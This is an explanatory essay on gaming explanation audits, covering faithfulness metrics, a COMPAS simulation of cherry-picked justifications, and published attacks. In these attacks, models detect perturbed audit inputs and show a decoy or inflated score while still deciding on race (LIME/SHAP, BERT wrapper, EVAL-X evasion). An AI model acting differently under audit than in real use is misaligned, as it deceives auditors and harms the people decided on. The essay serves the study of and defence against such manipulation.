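# How developers can game explanation audits when they know the metrics

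## Explanation audits and the scores they use

An explanation audit checks the reasons an organisation gives for a machine-learning model's decisions. Suppose a bank uses such a model to decide on loans. The model estimates a 70 per cent risk of default from an applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and postal code, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank must tell the applicant why, as several legal systems require in some form, and a supervisor will later test a sample of its letters. The bank knows that the supervisor will delete the factors named in the letter from the applicant's file, run the model again, and record how far the estimated risk falls. A large fall counts in the bank's favour.

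The bank can therefore draft several letters, run the supervisor's test on each draft in-house, and send the one that scores best. That letter may score well without describing the model well. Whether the bank would gain from this depends on the penalties and on what else the supervisor can see, and only field evidence can show whether any bank does it.

In this case, the bank is the explanation provider, which means it supplies the explanation of the model's decision. As usual, the provider also operates the model. The auditor is whoever checks the explanation, which could be a regulator, an outside examiner, a court, or a group of refused applicants who compare their letters. The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was mistaken or discriminatory, and perhaps what to change before applying again. The bank wants the refusal to stand and prefers to disclose little about its model.

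*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on the difference between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone involved wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model or scientists look for patterns in data, so a misleading explanation hurts the people who produced it. In an adversarial setting, the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, and the paper's standard example is a contested loan decision. The provider expects the recipient to use the explanation against it, so it has little reason to offer real insight. Repeated dealings could give it more reason, since a provider caught giving a false account loses trust, but a refused applicant often gets one letter and no further exchange. The paper also observes that much of the technical literature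 on explanation methods tacitly assumes cooperation, while the legal discussion that calls for those methods is mostly about disputes.

### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

Strictly speaking, an explanation describes how a model arrived at its output, while a justification supports the decision and may not describe how the model reached it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's postal code, and the bank writes that people with this much debt default more often than the average borrower. This statement supports the refusal, and anyone with the lending records can confirm that it is true, but it omits the postal code. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, prefer the word "justification" for this reason. They study a decision-maker that must account for its own decisions and so has a motive to defend them.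 Outsiders see the decisions and the stated reasons, but not how either was produced.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, use "justification" in a second sense, to mean an account of the norms and values that guide a system's deployment. They argue that people need this as well as a description of the mechanics. That seems right, but it concerns whether the bank should use such a model at all. An audit of individual letters checks only whether the reason in the letter is the one that produced the model's decision.

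Faithfulness usually means how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. For instance, a judge might read one beside a prediction of reoffending and take it for the model's real reasoning.

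Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be asked to grade faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need it. For the same reason, nobody can compile an answer key of correct explanations. Measuring whether explanations help people does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

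Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that a complicated model generally has no single true internal reason for an output, so even an expert with full access could not find one. The two positions have different implications for scores. If there is a fact about what drove the output, a score can estimate it, well or badly. If several accounts are equally defensible, the score partly determines which one counts as correct, so anyone who influences the score also influences which account is accepted. Under either position, some accounts are still better than others. Bordt and colleagues accept that simple checks can rule out methods whose explanations do not respond to the model at all. Beyond such checks, an auditor has to use a faithfulness metric, a computable score that stands in for a property nobody can observe directly.

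### LIME and SHAP

Many of the explanations that auditors might score are post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the decision without changing the model. A common type is feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a line in a loan file) a number for its influence on the output.

LIME is one of the two best-known attribution methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model without looking inside. To explain a model's output on a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which words are present. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula may use only a limited number of words, and their coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues claim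 only local faithfulness, meaning that the formula should match the model on inputs close to the original. They note that complete faithfulness is often impossible unless the explanation is a full description of the model.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows from game theory. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses the usual analogy, in which the features are players in a game, the prediction is the payout, and SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the average one among the players. Each feature's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join the game. If the bank's model gives the average applicant a 20 per cent risk and this applicant 70, SHAP has 50 points to distribute. It might assign 30 to debt, 25 to income and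 minus 5 to a long spell in the same job.

### How a perturbation test produces a score

A perturbation test, such as the supervisor's test on the bank's letters, removes or changes part of the input to see whether the output changes. For example, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative might label the sentence "The service was truly awful" as negative with a confidence of 0.90. An explanation names one or more words as the reason for that label, and auditors then take two measurements.

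Comprehensiveness is how far the confidence falls when the tester removes the named words:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the named words

Masking sufficiency is how well the confidence holds when the tester keeps only the named words:

masking sufficiency = confidence on the named words alone − confidence on the full text

A higher value is better for both. The table works them out for three rival explanations, with invented confidences throughout.

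| Words named | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence on them alone | Masking sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05 |
| "service" | 0.88 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35 |
| "was", "awful" | 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02 |

In the first two rows, "awful" scores better than "service" on both measures, as it should. If deleting "was" alone lowered the confidence only to 0.89, the word would have little effect on the model's output, yet naming it alongside "awful" in the last row still improves both scores. Comprehensiveness rises because the model treats the remaining fragment, "The service truly", like the start of a compliment. Masking sufficiency rises slightly because the model's confidence is higher with "was awful" than with "awful" alone. Jacovi and Goldberg trace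 tests of this kind to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined the two measures for general use in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Their version of sufficiency subtracts in the other order, so lower is better. To keep explanations from scoring well just because they are long, they fix the number of words at what human annotators typically mark, or average the result over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. Real scores are lower than the invented ones. On film reviews, LIME reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.19, and randomly chosen words reached 0.06. On a fact-checking dataset, explanations drawn from the model's attention weights (internal numbers that govern how much each word counts in a calculation) scored 0.037, against 0.034 for random words.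 The measure therefore separates some methods from chance. DeYoung and colleagues offered it as a starting point and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

A deeper difficulty lies in the texts that the test feeds to the model. "The service truly" is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model meets in normal use, and a fall in confidence may reflect the oddity of the fragment more than the importance of the missing words. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, point out that comprehensiveness and masking sufficiency can never add up to more than 1. The algebra behind that limit is worth a look. In the sum, the confidence on the full text appears once with a plus and once with a minus and drops out:

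comprehensiveness + masking sufficiency = confidence on the named words alone − confidence without the named words

For "awful" this gives 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. An auditor who adds the two scores therefore grades the explanation only on the model's output for two fragments that no customer would write.

Some direct evidence on how well such proxies measure faithfulness comes from a different family of metrics, those that grade the written explanations of language models. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested these metrics on cases where it is known which explanation is faithful. The researchers edited one copy of a model to encode Berlin as the capital of France and another copy to encode London. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons, so an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to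 the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A sound metric should score the matching explanation higher. Across four kinds of task and two language models, all seven metrics tested often failed to beat a random baseline. The test assumes that the planted fact drives the model's answer. Its result may not apply to comprehensiveness, but it is a reason not to trust a faithfulness metric without checking it.

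### Goodhart's law and three routes to a better score

A weak proxy can still be useful while nobody is trying to raise it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people are rewarded for raising it. Hsia and colleagues apply it to explanation metrics: "once optimized, they cease to be useful". Every score mixes some real faithfulness with some error, as the stray "was" in the table shows. A provider that scores many candidates and keeps the top one selects for both, and the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find one where a large error has raised the score.

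A provider that knows the metric has three ways to a better score.

The bank can choose a different explanation without changing the model. It may switch from LIME to SHAP, adjust the settings of either, or search directly for the set of factors that scores highest. With SHAP, it can also choose the reference group used to calculate the average prediction. If everyone in that group shares the applicant's postal code, the postal code cannot account for any of the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average, so it disappears from the explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that such choices give a provider enough room to find an explanation that suits it without an outright attack on the explanation method.

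Perturbation tests run on mutilated inputs, which Hsia and colleagues note are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. A provider can therefore change how the model handles mutilated inputs without changing its behaviour on ordinary ones. If the review model returned a confidence of 0 whenever "awful" was missing, the comprehensiveness of that explanation would rise from 0.40 to 0.90, the maximum for the sentence, with no change to the prediction or the explanation.

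A provider can also choose the metric's settings, such as what replaces a deleted pixel or word, how much to delete at a time, and how to combine the results into one number. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits, using a score on which lower is better. When they replaced pixels with random noise, a method called Saliency came first with 20.23 and one called LRP came last with 25.19. When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP came first with 19.31. Both replacements are in common use. A provider can do this only if it runs the metric itself or has a say in its settings, and the bank in the opening case does neither.

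Developers can do all of this without intending to deceive anyone. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe how researchers normally choose a metric's settings using their own judgement and earlier studies, because there is no correct answer to tune against and trying every option is impractical. Choosing an explanation method by its score is just as ordinary. An engineer at the bank who reads the results of DeYoung and colleagues will see that LIME does particularly well on faithfulness and may reasonably adopt it. Part of LIME's lead may come from its similarity to the test, since both involve deleting words and measuring how the output changes. The engineer would still have chosen LIME for its score, but an auditor would find no sign of an intent to deceive.

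## A simulation of justifications chosen for their audit scores

Zhou and Joachims simulated a provider that intends to deceive and whose developers know which metrics the auditors will use. The simulation used public records and involved no real provider or audit. They presented the work at a workshop in 2022 and published a revised version, with the same main results, in 2023.

### The cases and the four decision systems

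The records concern COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes obtaining the scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matching them to later criminal records. Its main sample has 6,172 defendants, of whom 2,809 (46 per cent) reoffended within two years. Zhou and Joachims put 4,937 of these cases into a reference set, which stands in for public records that anyone can consult. The other 1,235 are test cases, whose decisions the provider has to defend.

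Four decision systems label each test case as low-risk or high-risk:

- The original system uses the labels that ProPublica derived from COMPAS, with scores of 1 to 4 as low-risk and anything above as high-risk.
- The racist system sorts defendants by race and cuts the list so that the share of high-risk labels matches the original system's.
- The oracle labels everyone correctly, according to whether they went on to reoffend.
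- The random system hands out labels by chance, in the original proportions.

The original system is an imperfect control for the racist one because it may also be biased. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, argued that the scores were unbiased on other measures.

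The records also overstate reoffending. Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica dropped people with too short a follow-up period only if they had not reoffended. This raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1 per cent in the file of 7,214 people from which Zhou and Joachims started, compared with Barenstein's corrected figure of 36.2 per cent. A defendant who checked a justification against these records would be comparing it with an average reoffending rate that is too high.

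### Finding a reason for almost any decision

Every justification in the simulation is a claim that people who share certain characteristics with the defendant are significantly more or less likely to reoffend than arrested people in general. For example, a high-risk label might come with the claim that people with five prior convictions and a felony charge reoffend significantly more often.

A justification must be simple, verifiable and relevant. It is simple if it cites at most two characteristics (three in a second run), verifiable if it passes a significance test on the reference set, and relevant if it fits the defendant and points the same way as the decision. The provider may draw on six fields: juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, other juvenile convictions, total prior convictions, and the degree and description of the current charge. It avoids race, sex and age because citing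 them would look unethical or illegal. None of the criteria requires the decision system to have used the characteristics cited, and the racist system uses none of them.

Six fields give 6 single characteristics and 15 pairs, so the provider can try up to 21 statements for each defendant, or 41 if triples are allowed. The provider tests them all. A statement passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's reoffending rate does not overlap with the interval for the whole reference set. With an overall rate near 46 per cent, a statement about a group of 100 people would pass if the group's reoffending rate were roughly 58 per cent or more, or 33 per cent or less.

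Any such test sometimes passes a difference that is due to chance, so someone who runs 21 tests and reports one success has had 21 chances to get a lucky result. The usual remedy for this multiple-comparisons problem is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Zhou and Joachims apply no correction because a defendant sees only one statement and doesn't know how many the provider tried.

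Luck probably accounts for only part of this. A defendant with many prior convictions and a minor current charge may belong to one group that really does reoffend more than average and another that reoffends less. Statements about both groups would survive a correction, and the provider could still pick whichever suited the decision. Zhou and Joachims do not report how many of their statements would survive a correction, so it is unclear how much an auditor would gain by requiring one.

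The table gives the results with at most two characteristics.

| Decision system | Usable reasons both ways | Only for the decision | Only against it | Decisions the provider can defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 846 | 284 | 105 | 91.5% |
| Racist | 846 | 243 | 146 | 88.2% |
| Oracle | 846 | 286 | 103 | 91.7% |
| Random | 846 | 182 | 207 | 83.2% |

The 846 cases in the first column make up 68.5 per cent of the test set. They are the same in every row because they depend on the defendants' records and not on the decisions. A developer could therefore defend 68.5 per cent of the decisions made by even a system built to contradict the evidence wherever possible. The four systems differ only on the remaining 389 cases, where all the usable statements support the same decision. The original system makes that decision in 73 per cent of those cases, the racist system in 62 per cent and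 the random system in 47 per cent.

Allowing a third characteristic raises the racist system's figure only from 88.2 to 88.3 per cent. There are more combinations to try, but each covers fewer people and so is less likely to reach significance. Zhou and Joachims speculate that a dataset with more fields would make even more decisions defensible. That is plausible, since a bank may hold hundreds of fields on an applicant, but they tested only this dataset.

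### Scoring all the justifications together

Defendants might pool their letters, or an auditor might collect them. For this second scenario, Zhou and Joachims assume that every case, decision and justification is public, and they score the whole set with three measures from Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. The first two start from a score for each case and average it over all cases:

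consistency = share of the cases with the same justification that received the same decision

cross-case sufficiency = share of the cases the justification could apply to that received the same decision

Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that recognises landscapes and gives "the image contains a zebra" as its explanation for the label "savannah". Consistency requires that all images with this explanation get the label "savannah". Cross-case sufficiency requires that all images containing a zebra get that label, including one where the model's explanation was a baobab tree.

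In the COMPAS setting, suppose that ten defendants have two prior convictions and a felony charge, and that the model rates six of them high-risk. The provider gives these facts as its reasons to five of the six and gives other reasons to everyone else. For those five, consistency is 5/5 = 1, while cross-case sufficiency is 6/10 = 0.6.

The third measure, uniqueness, is the share of cases whose justification nobody else received, and lower is better. Without it, a provider could give every defendant a different reason and still score perfectly on consistency, because each justification would be compared only with itself. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot check such a system from any finite sample. Two explainers can give identical explanations on every sample while one has true scores of 1 and the other 0.5. Their estimator therefore gives one-off explanations a score of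 zero. Zhou and Joachims evidently calculated consistency directly from the definition, since they report exactly 1 for sets in which 2 to 3 per cent of justifications were one-offs.

Dasgupta and colleagues call the second measure "sufficiency", a name it shares with masking sufficiency, which tests a single input by deleting parts of it. The choice of metric can matter a good deal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that masking sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third metric called infidelity can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. A regulator that asked for "sufficiency" without defining it would let the provider choose the more flattering version.

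Measuring cross-case sufficiency also requires justifications that state a condition someone can check on other cases. *DISCRET* (2024), which presents a method for explaining estimates of treatment effects, reports cross-case sufficiency only for methods that produce rules. The COMPAS template states a checkable condition, but a bank letter that cites "level of debt" would do so only if it said how much debt.

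### How the provider picks, and what it scores

The developers choose a justification for each test case separately, without knowing which other cases will come up. They first look for a usable statement that supports the decision. If there are several, they use the reference set to estimate which one conflicts least with the model's other decisions, and choose that one. When no usable statement supports the decision, an "agree-only" provider gives no justification, and a "must-justify" provider gives the opposing statement with the fewest conflicts.

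An agree-only provider always has a consistency of 1. The statement that a certain group reoffends more often can accompany only a high-risk label, so any two defendants who receive it have the same label. This is true for any decision system, including the random one. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that SHAP has perfect consistency for a similar reason. Its attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and a fixed average, so two cases with identical attributions must have the same prediction.

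For must-justify providers, consistency differs between systems, but the differences shrink quickly as the number of characteristics increases. With two characteristics, the original system scores 0.905, the racist system 0.894 and the random system 0.855. With three, all four systems fall between 0.985 and 0.990.

That leaves cross-case sufficiency to separate the systems. These are the agree-only scores with at most two characteristics:

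| Decision system | Consistency | Cross-case sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.022 |
| Racist | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.026 |
| Oracle | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.020 |
| Random | 1.000 | 0.493 | 0.031 |

The random system's 0.493 is about what chance would produce. Roughly 46 per cent of defendants have a high-risk label, so two defendants picked at random share a label with probability 0.46² + 0.54², or about 0.50. The racist system does better than chance, presumably because race correlates with the criminal records that the justifications cite.

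Zhou and Joachims describe their selection rule as naive, and a cleverer provider might improve on it, though perhaps not by much for cross-case sufficiency. Each case's score there depends only on its own justification, so choosing the best statement for each case should come close to the best total the template allows. Coordinating justifications across cases would help more with uniqueness, or with consistency under must-justify. A provider could also change the model itself, as in the fairwashing attacks that present an unfair model as a fair one, but the simulation keeps each decision system fixed.

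Agree-only scores also leave out cases that received no justification, which make up 8.5 per cent of the original system's cases and 11.8 per cent of the racist system's. Under must-justify, which includes them, sufficiency falls to 0.648 for the original system and 0.595 for the racist one. An auditor who used the agree-only score without checking how many decisions it covered would reward a provider for leaving awkward cases unjustified.

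### Why no threshold separates bad faith from simplification

An auditor normally sees one provider, and so one row of the table. A cross-case sufficiency of 0.61 could mean the provider is hiding its use of race. It could also mean the provider is honest but has to describe a complicated model with two characteristics, in which case many of its statements will fit people who got the opposite decision. A pass mark of 0.5 would catch only the random system. A pass mark of 0.64 would separate the racist system from the original, but only someone who had already seen both scores would know to choose it.

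Results for other explanation methods are little help in setting a pass mark. Dasgupta and colleagues scored several methods that explained a model's predictions about film reviews by highlighting words. A method that used full knowledge of the model reached a cross-case sufficiency of 0.71. Anchors, which searches for a rule that nearly always yields the same prediction, reached 0.61, and always highlighting the first word reached 0.48. These figures are not directly comparable with the COMPAS results because the data and the way of estimating the score were different. They still show that a method designed to be faithful can score 0.61.

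The right pass mark would also depend on who is in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues split a set of census records into two populations with different mixes of income, and Anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP in the other.

Zhou and Joachims did not run an honest explanation system under the same limit of two or three characteristics, which is the comparison an auditor would most want. All four rows, including the one for the original COMPAS labels, come from the same cherry-picking provider. The provider's 0.667 for COMPAS would look suspicious if an honest two-characteristic account scored 0.80, but slightly better than the honest account if that scored 0.65. Without that figure, the simulation doesn't show how much an auditor could learn from the score alone.

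### Rival justifications built by the auditor

Comparing rival justifications worked better than looking for a threshold. Zhou and Joachims imagined an auditor who builds a second set of justifications for the same decisions, using the same template but allowing race as a characteristic. The table shows cross-case sufficiency for agree-only justifications with up to three characteristics.

| Decision system | Without race | With race | Change |
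|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6707 | 0.6868 | +0.0161 |
| Racist | 0.6174 | 0.9227 | +0.3053 |
| Oracle | 0.6682 | 0.6811 | +0.0129 |
| Random | 0.4980 | 0.5025 | +0.0045 |

The racist system stands out. The share of its decisions with a usable justification also rises, from 88.3 to 99.4 per cent. Its sufficiency stays below 1, probably because the cut-off falls within a racial group, so some people of the same race receive different labels.

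The other three scores rise a little as well, since an extra field gives more statements to choose from. Uniqueness also rises, from 0.042 to 0.076 for the original system, so some of the gain may come from narrower reasons that fit fewer people. An auditor needs to separate this general gain from the effect of race. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) describes a suitable control, used in a separate audit of COMPAS data, which shuffles the race column at random so that each race keeps its total but the labels no longer match the right people. Repeating the comparison with the shuffled column would show how much any additional field adds.

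The racist system is also unusually easy to detect because it uses only race. The original system gains 0.016 when race is allowed, compared with 0.013 for the oracle, which is built to follow only what defendants later did. Yet ProPublica found that race helped to predict COMPAS scores. A model that gave race a modest weight among many other factors could pass this comparison.

The auditor in this comparison does not use the provider's justifications, so the provider cannot game the audit by choosing them well. Zhou and Joachims observe that anyone with the case records and the decisions could make the same comparison without a right to an explanation. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audited several risk scores in a similar way. They trained one transparent model to imitate the score and another to predict the real outcomes from the same fields, then compared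 the two. The Chicago Police data had 16 fields, and the police said that their risk score used eight of them. The imitating model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest.

The method depends on the auditor having the right fields. Tan and colleagues devised a statistical test for missing fields and concluded that ProPublica's data probably lack at least one key feature that COMPAS uses. In the simulation, race was in the file and the auditor knew to try it. If a bank's model relied on a field that the auditor had never received, rival justifications would reveal this only if another field in the auditor's data was a proxy for it. An auditor who could run the model directly could also use other methods, for example changing one field and checking whether the decision changed.

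Zhou and Joachims recommend that auditors give more weight to outcomes across the whole system than to the provider's reasons, while leaving room for good-faith explanations to individuals. System-wide evidence may not be enough for an individual because, as *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out, it cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. A refused applicant who learns that the bank's model relies heavily on postal codes has grounds for complaint, but still does not know whether the postal code decided the application.

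## Experiments that raise the score by changing the model or searching for the explanation

The COMPAS simulation kept each decision system fixed and let the provider choose among a few dozen statements. A provider usually controls the model too, so it can change how the model responds during a test. It can also search through far more explanations than anyone could draft by hand. Researchers have tried both on their own models, which shows what a provider could do but isn't evidence that any provider has done it.

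### A biased model that looks harmless to LIME and SHAP

A model that detects the altered inputs in a perturbation test can treat them differently from real ones. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to the same manipulation because they also run the model on altered copies of the input.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this. They made altered copies of the COMPAS records the way LIME does for tables, by adding random noise to every field, and plotted the copies and originals together in two dimensions. The two sets visibly differed, which suggested that a classifier could learn to tell them apart. They then built a system from three models. The first guesses whether an input is real or altered. It sends real inputs to a biased model, which decides from a sensitive feature alone, such as race, and altered inputs to a decoy model, which decides from an innocuous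 feature. Real people therefore get biased decisions, while an auditor who runs LIME mostly sees the decoy model's decisions.

The table gives results for a single decoy on the tenth of each dataset that the researchers held back for testing.

| Dataset | Records | Sensitive feature | Decoy displaced it in LIME | Decoy displaced it in SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
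| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | White share of population | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The decoy in German Credit was a real field, the loan rate as a percentage of income, which would look like an acceptable reason in a refusal letter. The researchers used an invented field in the other two datasets.

The system built to deceive LIME made the same decisions as the biased model on every held-out record, but the version built for SHAP matched it on only 91 per cent of records in COMPAS, 80 per cent in German Credit and 75 per cent in Communities and Crime. In the remaining cases the third model misclassified a real record as an altered one, so a bank that hid its bias this way would have to accept some decisions it did not want.

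The attack also depended on knowing the auditor's method. A system built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and one built for SHAP worked against LIME with varying success. Knowing the method's exact settings mattered less, since the COMPAS attacks still worked when the researchers changed the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of clusters in SHAP's reference group.

Fairwashing, which Aïvodji and colleagues described in 2019, does not require changing the model that makes the decisions. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), the provider builds a proxy model that appears fair to an auditor who relies on explanations, then uses it to supply acceptable reasons for the unfair model's decisions. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The experiments with LIME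 and SHAP support a narrower claim, that an auditor using the default 2020 versions could miss a model that used only race. A later section covers subsequent research on detecting such attacks.

Some refusal letters include a counterfactual explanation, which tells applicants what would have to change for them to succeed. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models on the Communities and Crime dataset that seemed to require equally large changes from both groups. With one standard search method, the required change averaged 35.68 for the protected group and 35.31 for everyone else. Adding a small prearranged alteration to the unprotected group's records before the search reduced that group's average to 1.76. This works because the search improves step by step from the applicant's own record, so a slightly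 different starting point can lead to a much closer solution.

### Raising comprehensiveness without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues changed an explanation's score without changing the explanation, whereas the attack in the LIME and SHAP experiments changed what the explanation showed. They released the work in 2023 and published it in conference proceedings in March 2024.

They trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, to classify texts from the ERASER datasets, and took the highest-ranked 10 per cent of words as the explanation. They then trained a second BERT model to recognise the kind of input. For a task with two labels there are five kinds: a complete text, the explanation for either label on its own, and a text with the explanation for either label removed. Training examples were easy to produce because anyone with the explanations can cut up the texts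 as the auditor does.

A wrapper combines the two models. When the detector detects a complete text, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual answer. When it detects a text with its explanation for "positive" removed, the wrapper sets the confidence in "positive" to 0. When it detects a text containing only that explanation, the wrapper sets the confidence to 1.

The table shows scores before and after on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input moves from a blank input to the real text.

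| Dataset and explanation method | Comprehensiveness before | After | Masking sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Films, Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Films, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

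The classifier's F1 score on complete texts stayed at 92.4 on films and 58.4 on BoolQ. Comprehensiveness rose far more than masking sufficiency because it had more room to rise. On films, the original classifier was still 77.7 per cent confident on average without the explanatory words, so its confidence could fall a long way. It was already 85.8 per cent confident on the explanatory words alone, which left less room for masking sufficiency to improve.

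The gain depended on the detector's accuracy. With LIME on BoolQ, the detector was 99.8 per cent accurate and the two scores summed to 1.00, the maximum. With attention on the same dataset, the detector was 91.8 per cent accurate and the scores summed to 0.75. Detector errors can also affect ordinary predictions. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, F1 fell from 90.7 to 89.2 in the worst case, presumably because the wrapper mistook some complete texts for test inputs.

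Even random words can get a high score this way. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.10 to 0.75, while LIME scored 0.31 without it. (The paper also reports this comparison for films and BoolQ, but prints identical figures for both, probably through a copying error.) The bank could likewise name debt in every letter and make the model's risk estimate fall sharply whenever the debt field is blank, while the postal code still decided real applications.

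An auditor might have exposed the wrapper by running LIME on the wrapped model. The explanations stayed the same because Hsia and colleagues computed them from the original classifier. LIME also runs the model on texts with missing words, so it might have produced different words from the ones submitted. The paper does not report trying this.

### Metrics built to repair the weakness

One repair is to train a new model on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. The best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the features that an explanation names from the training data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, point out that the pattern of deletions can reveal the label. If an explainer always picked words from the first half of positive reviews and the second half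 of negative ones, the new model could infer the label from where the gaps are. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that retrained models can therefore give high scores to explainers that encode the label in their choice of features. Hsia and colleagues add that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found such encoding in L2X, a method that trains one model to select features and another to predict from the selection. They limited the selection to one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predicting model still identified 96 per cent of the digits. One pixel cannot show which digit it belongs to, so the selecting model had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

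To detect explanations that encode the label, EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on inputs in which each feature has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the label during training. The evaluator then predicts the label from only the features that the explanation selects. If it does much worse than a model that sees the whole input, the explanation probably encodes the label.

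Hsia and colleagues easily got past EVAL-X. For each word in the training set, they calculated how much more often it appears under one label than under the other. To "explain" a positive prediction, they listed the words in the review that were most typical of positive reviews, which requires knowing nothing about the model except its predicted label. They counted an explanation as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10 per cent below the classifier's 92.5 per cent. With one word, the evaluator's accuracy was 61.5 per cent, so the explanation would have been detected. With ten words it was 83.7 per cent, which was enough to pass, and with a hundred it was 92.4 per cent.

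They also tried a version that targeted the evaluator. A provider that has the evaluator can search for a word that makes it return the desired label. Otherwise, the provider can train its own copies, since the training recipe is public and the data are the classifier's own. Explanations chosen by a vote of four such copies passed the accuracy check at 50 words or more.

The word lists may not be a trick, since "superb" is evidence that a review is positive. EVAL-X measures whether the named words predict the label, and Hsia and colleagues note that it was never mainly about explaining a particular model. It scores justifications, in the sense used for the bank's letters. A provider can give a good justification without consulting its model, as the COMPAS provider did.

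Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, worked out what EVAL-X can and cannot guarantee. They call an explanation "encoding" if its choice of features reveals something about the label that the features' values don't. For example, a bank might judge applicants in one postal code by debt and everyone else by income, and send each applicant a letter naming only the factor it used. The choice of factor depends on the postal code, which no letter mentions.

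Their formal example has the same structure. Three fields, a, b and c, are each 0 or 1 at random. When c is 1, the outcome matches a in 90 per cent of cases, and when c is 0 it matches b in 90 per cent. An encoding explanation shows only a in the first situation and only b in the second. The evaluator sees the value but not why the explainer chose it, so it expects a match with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. EVAL-X averages the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and higher is better:

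encoding explanation: 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

always showing c: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

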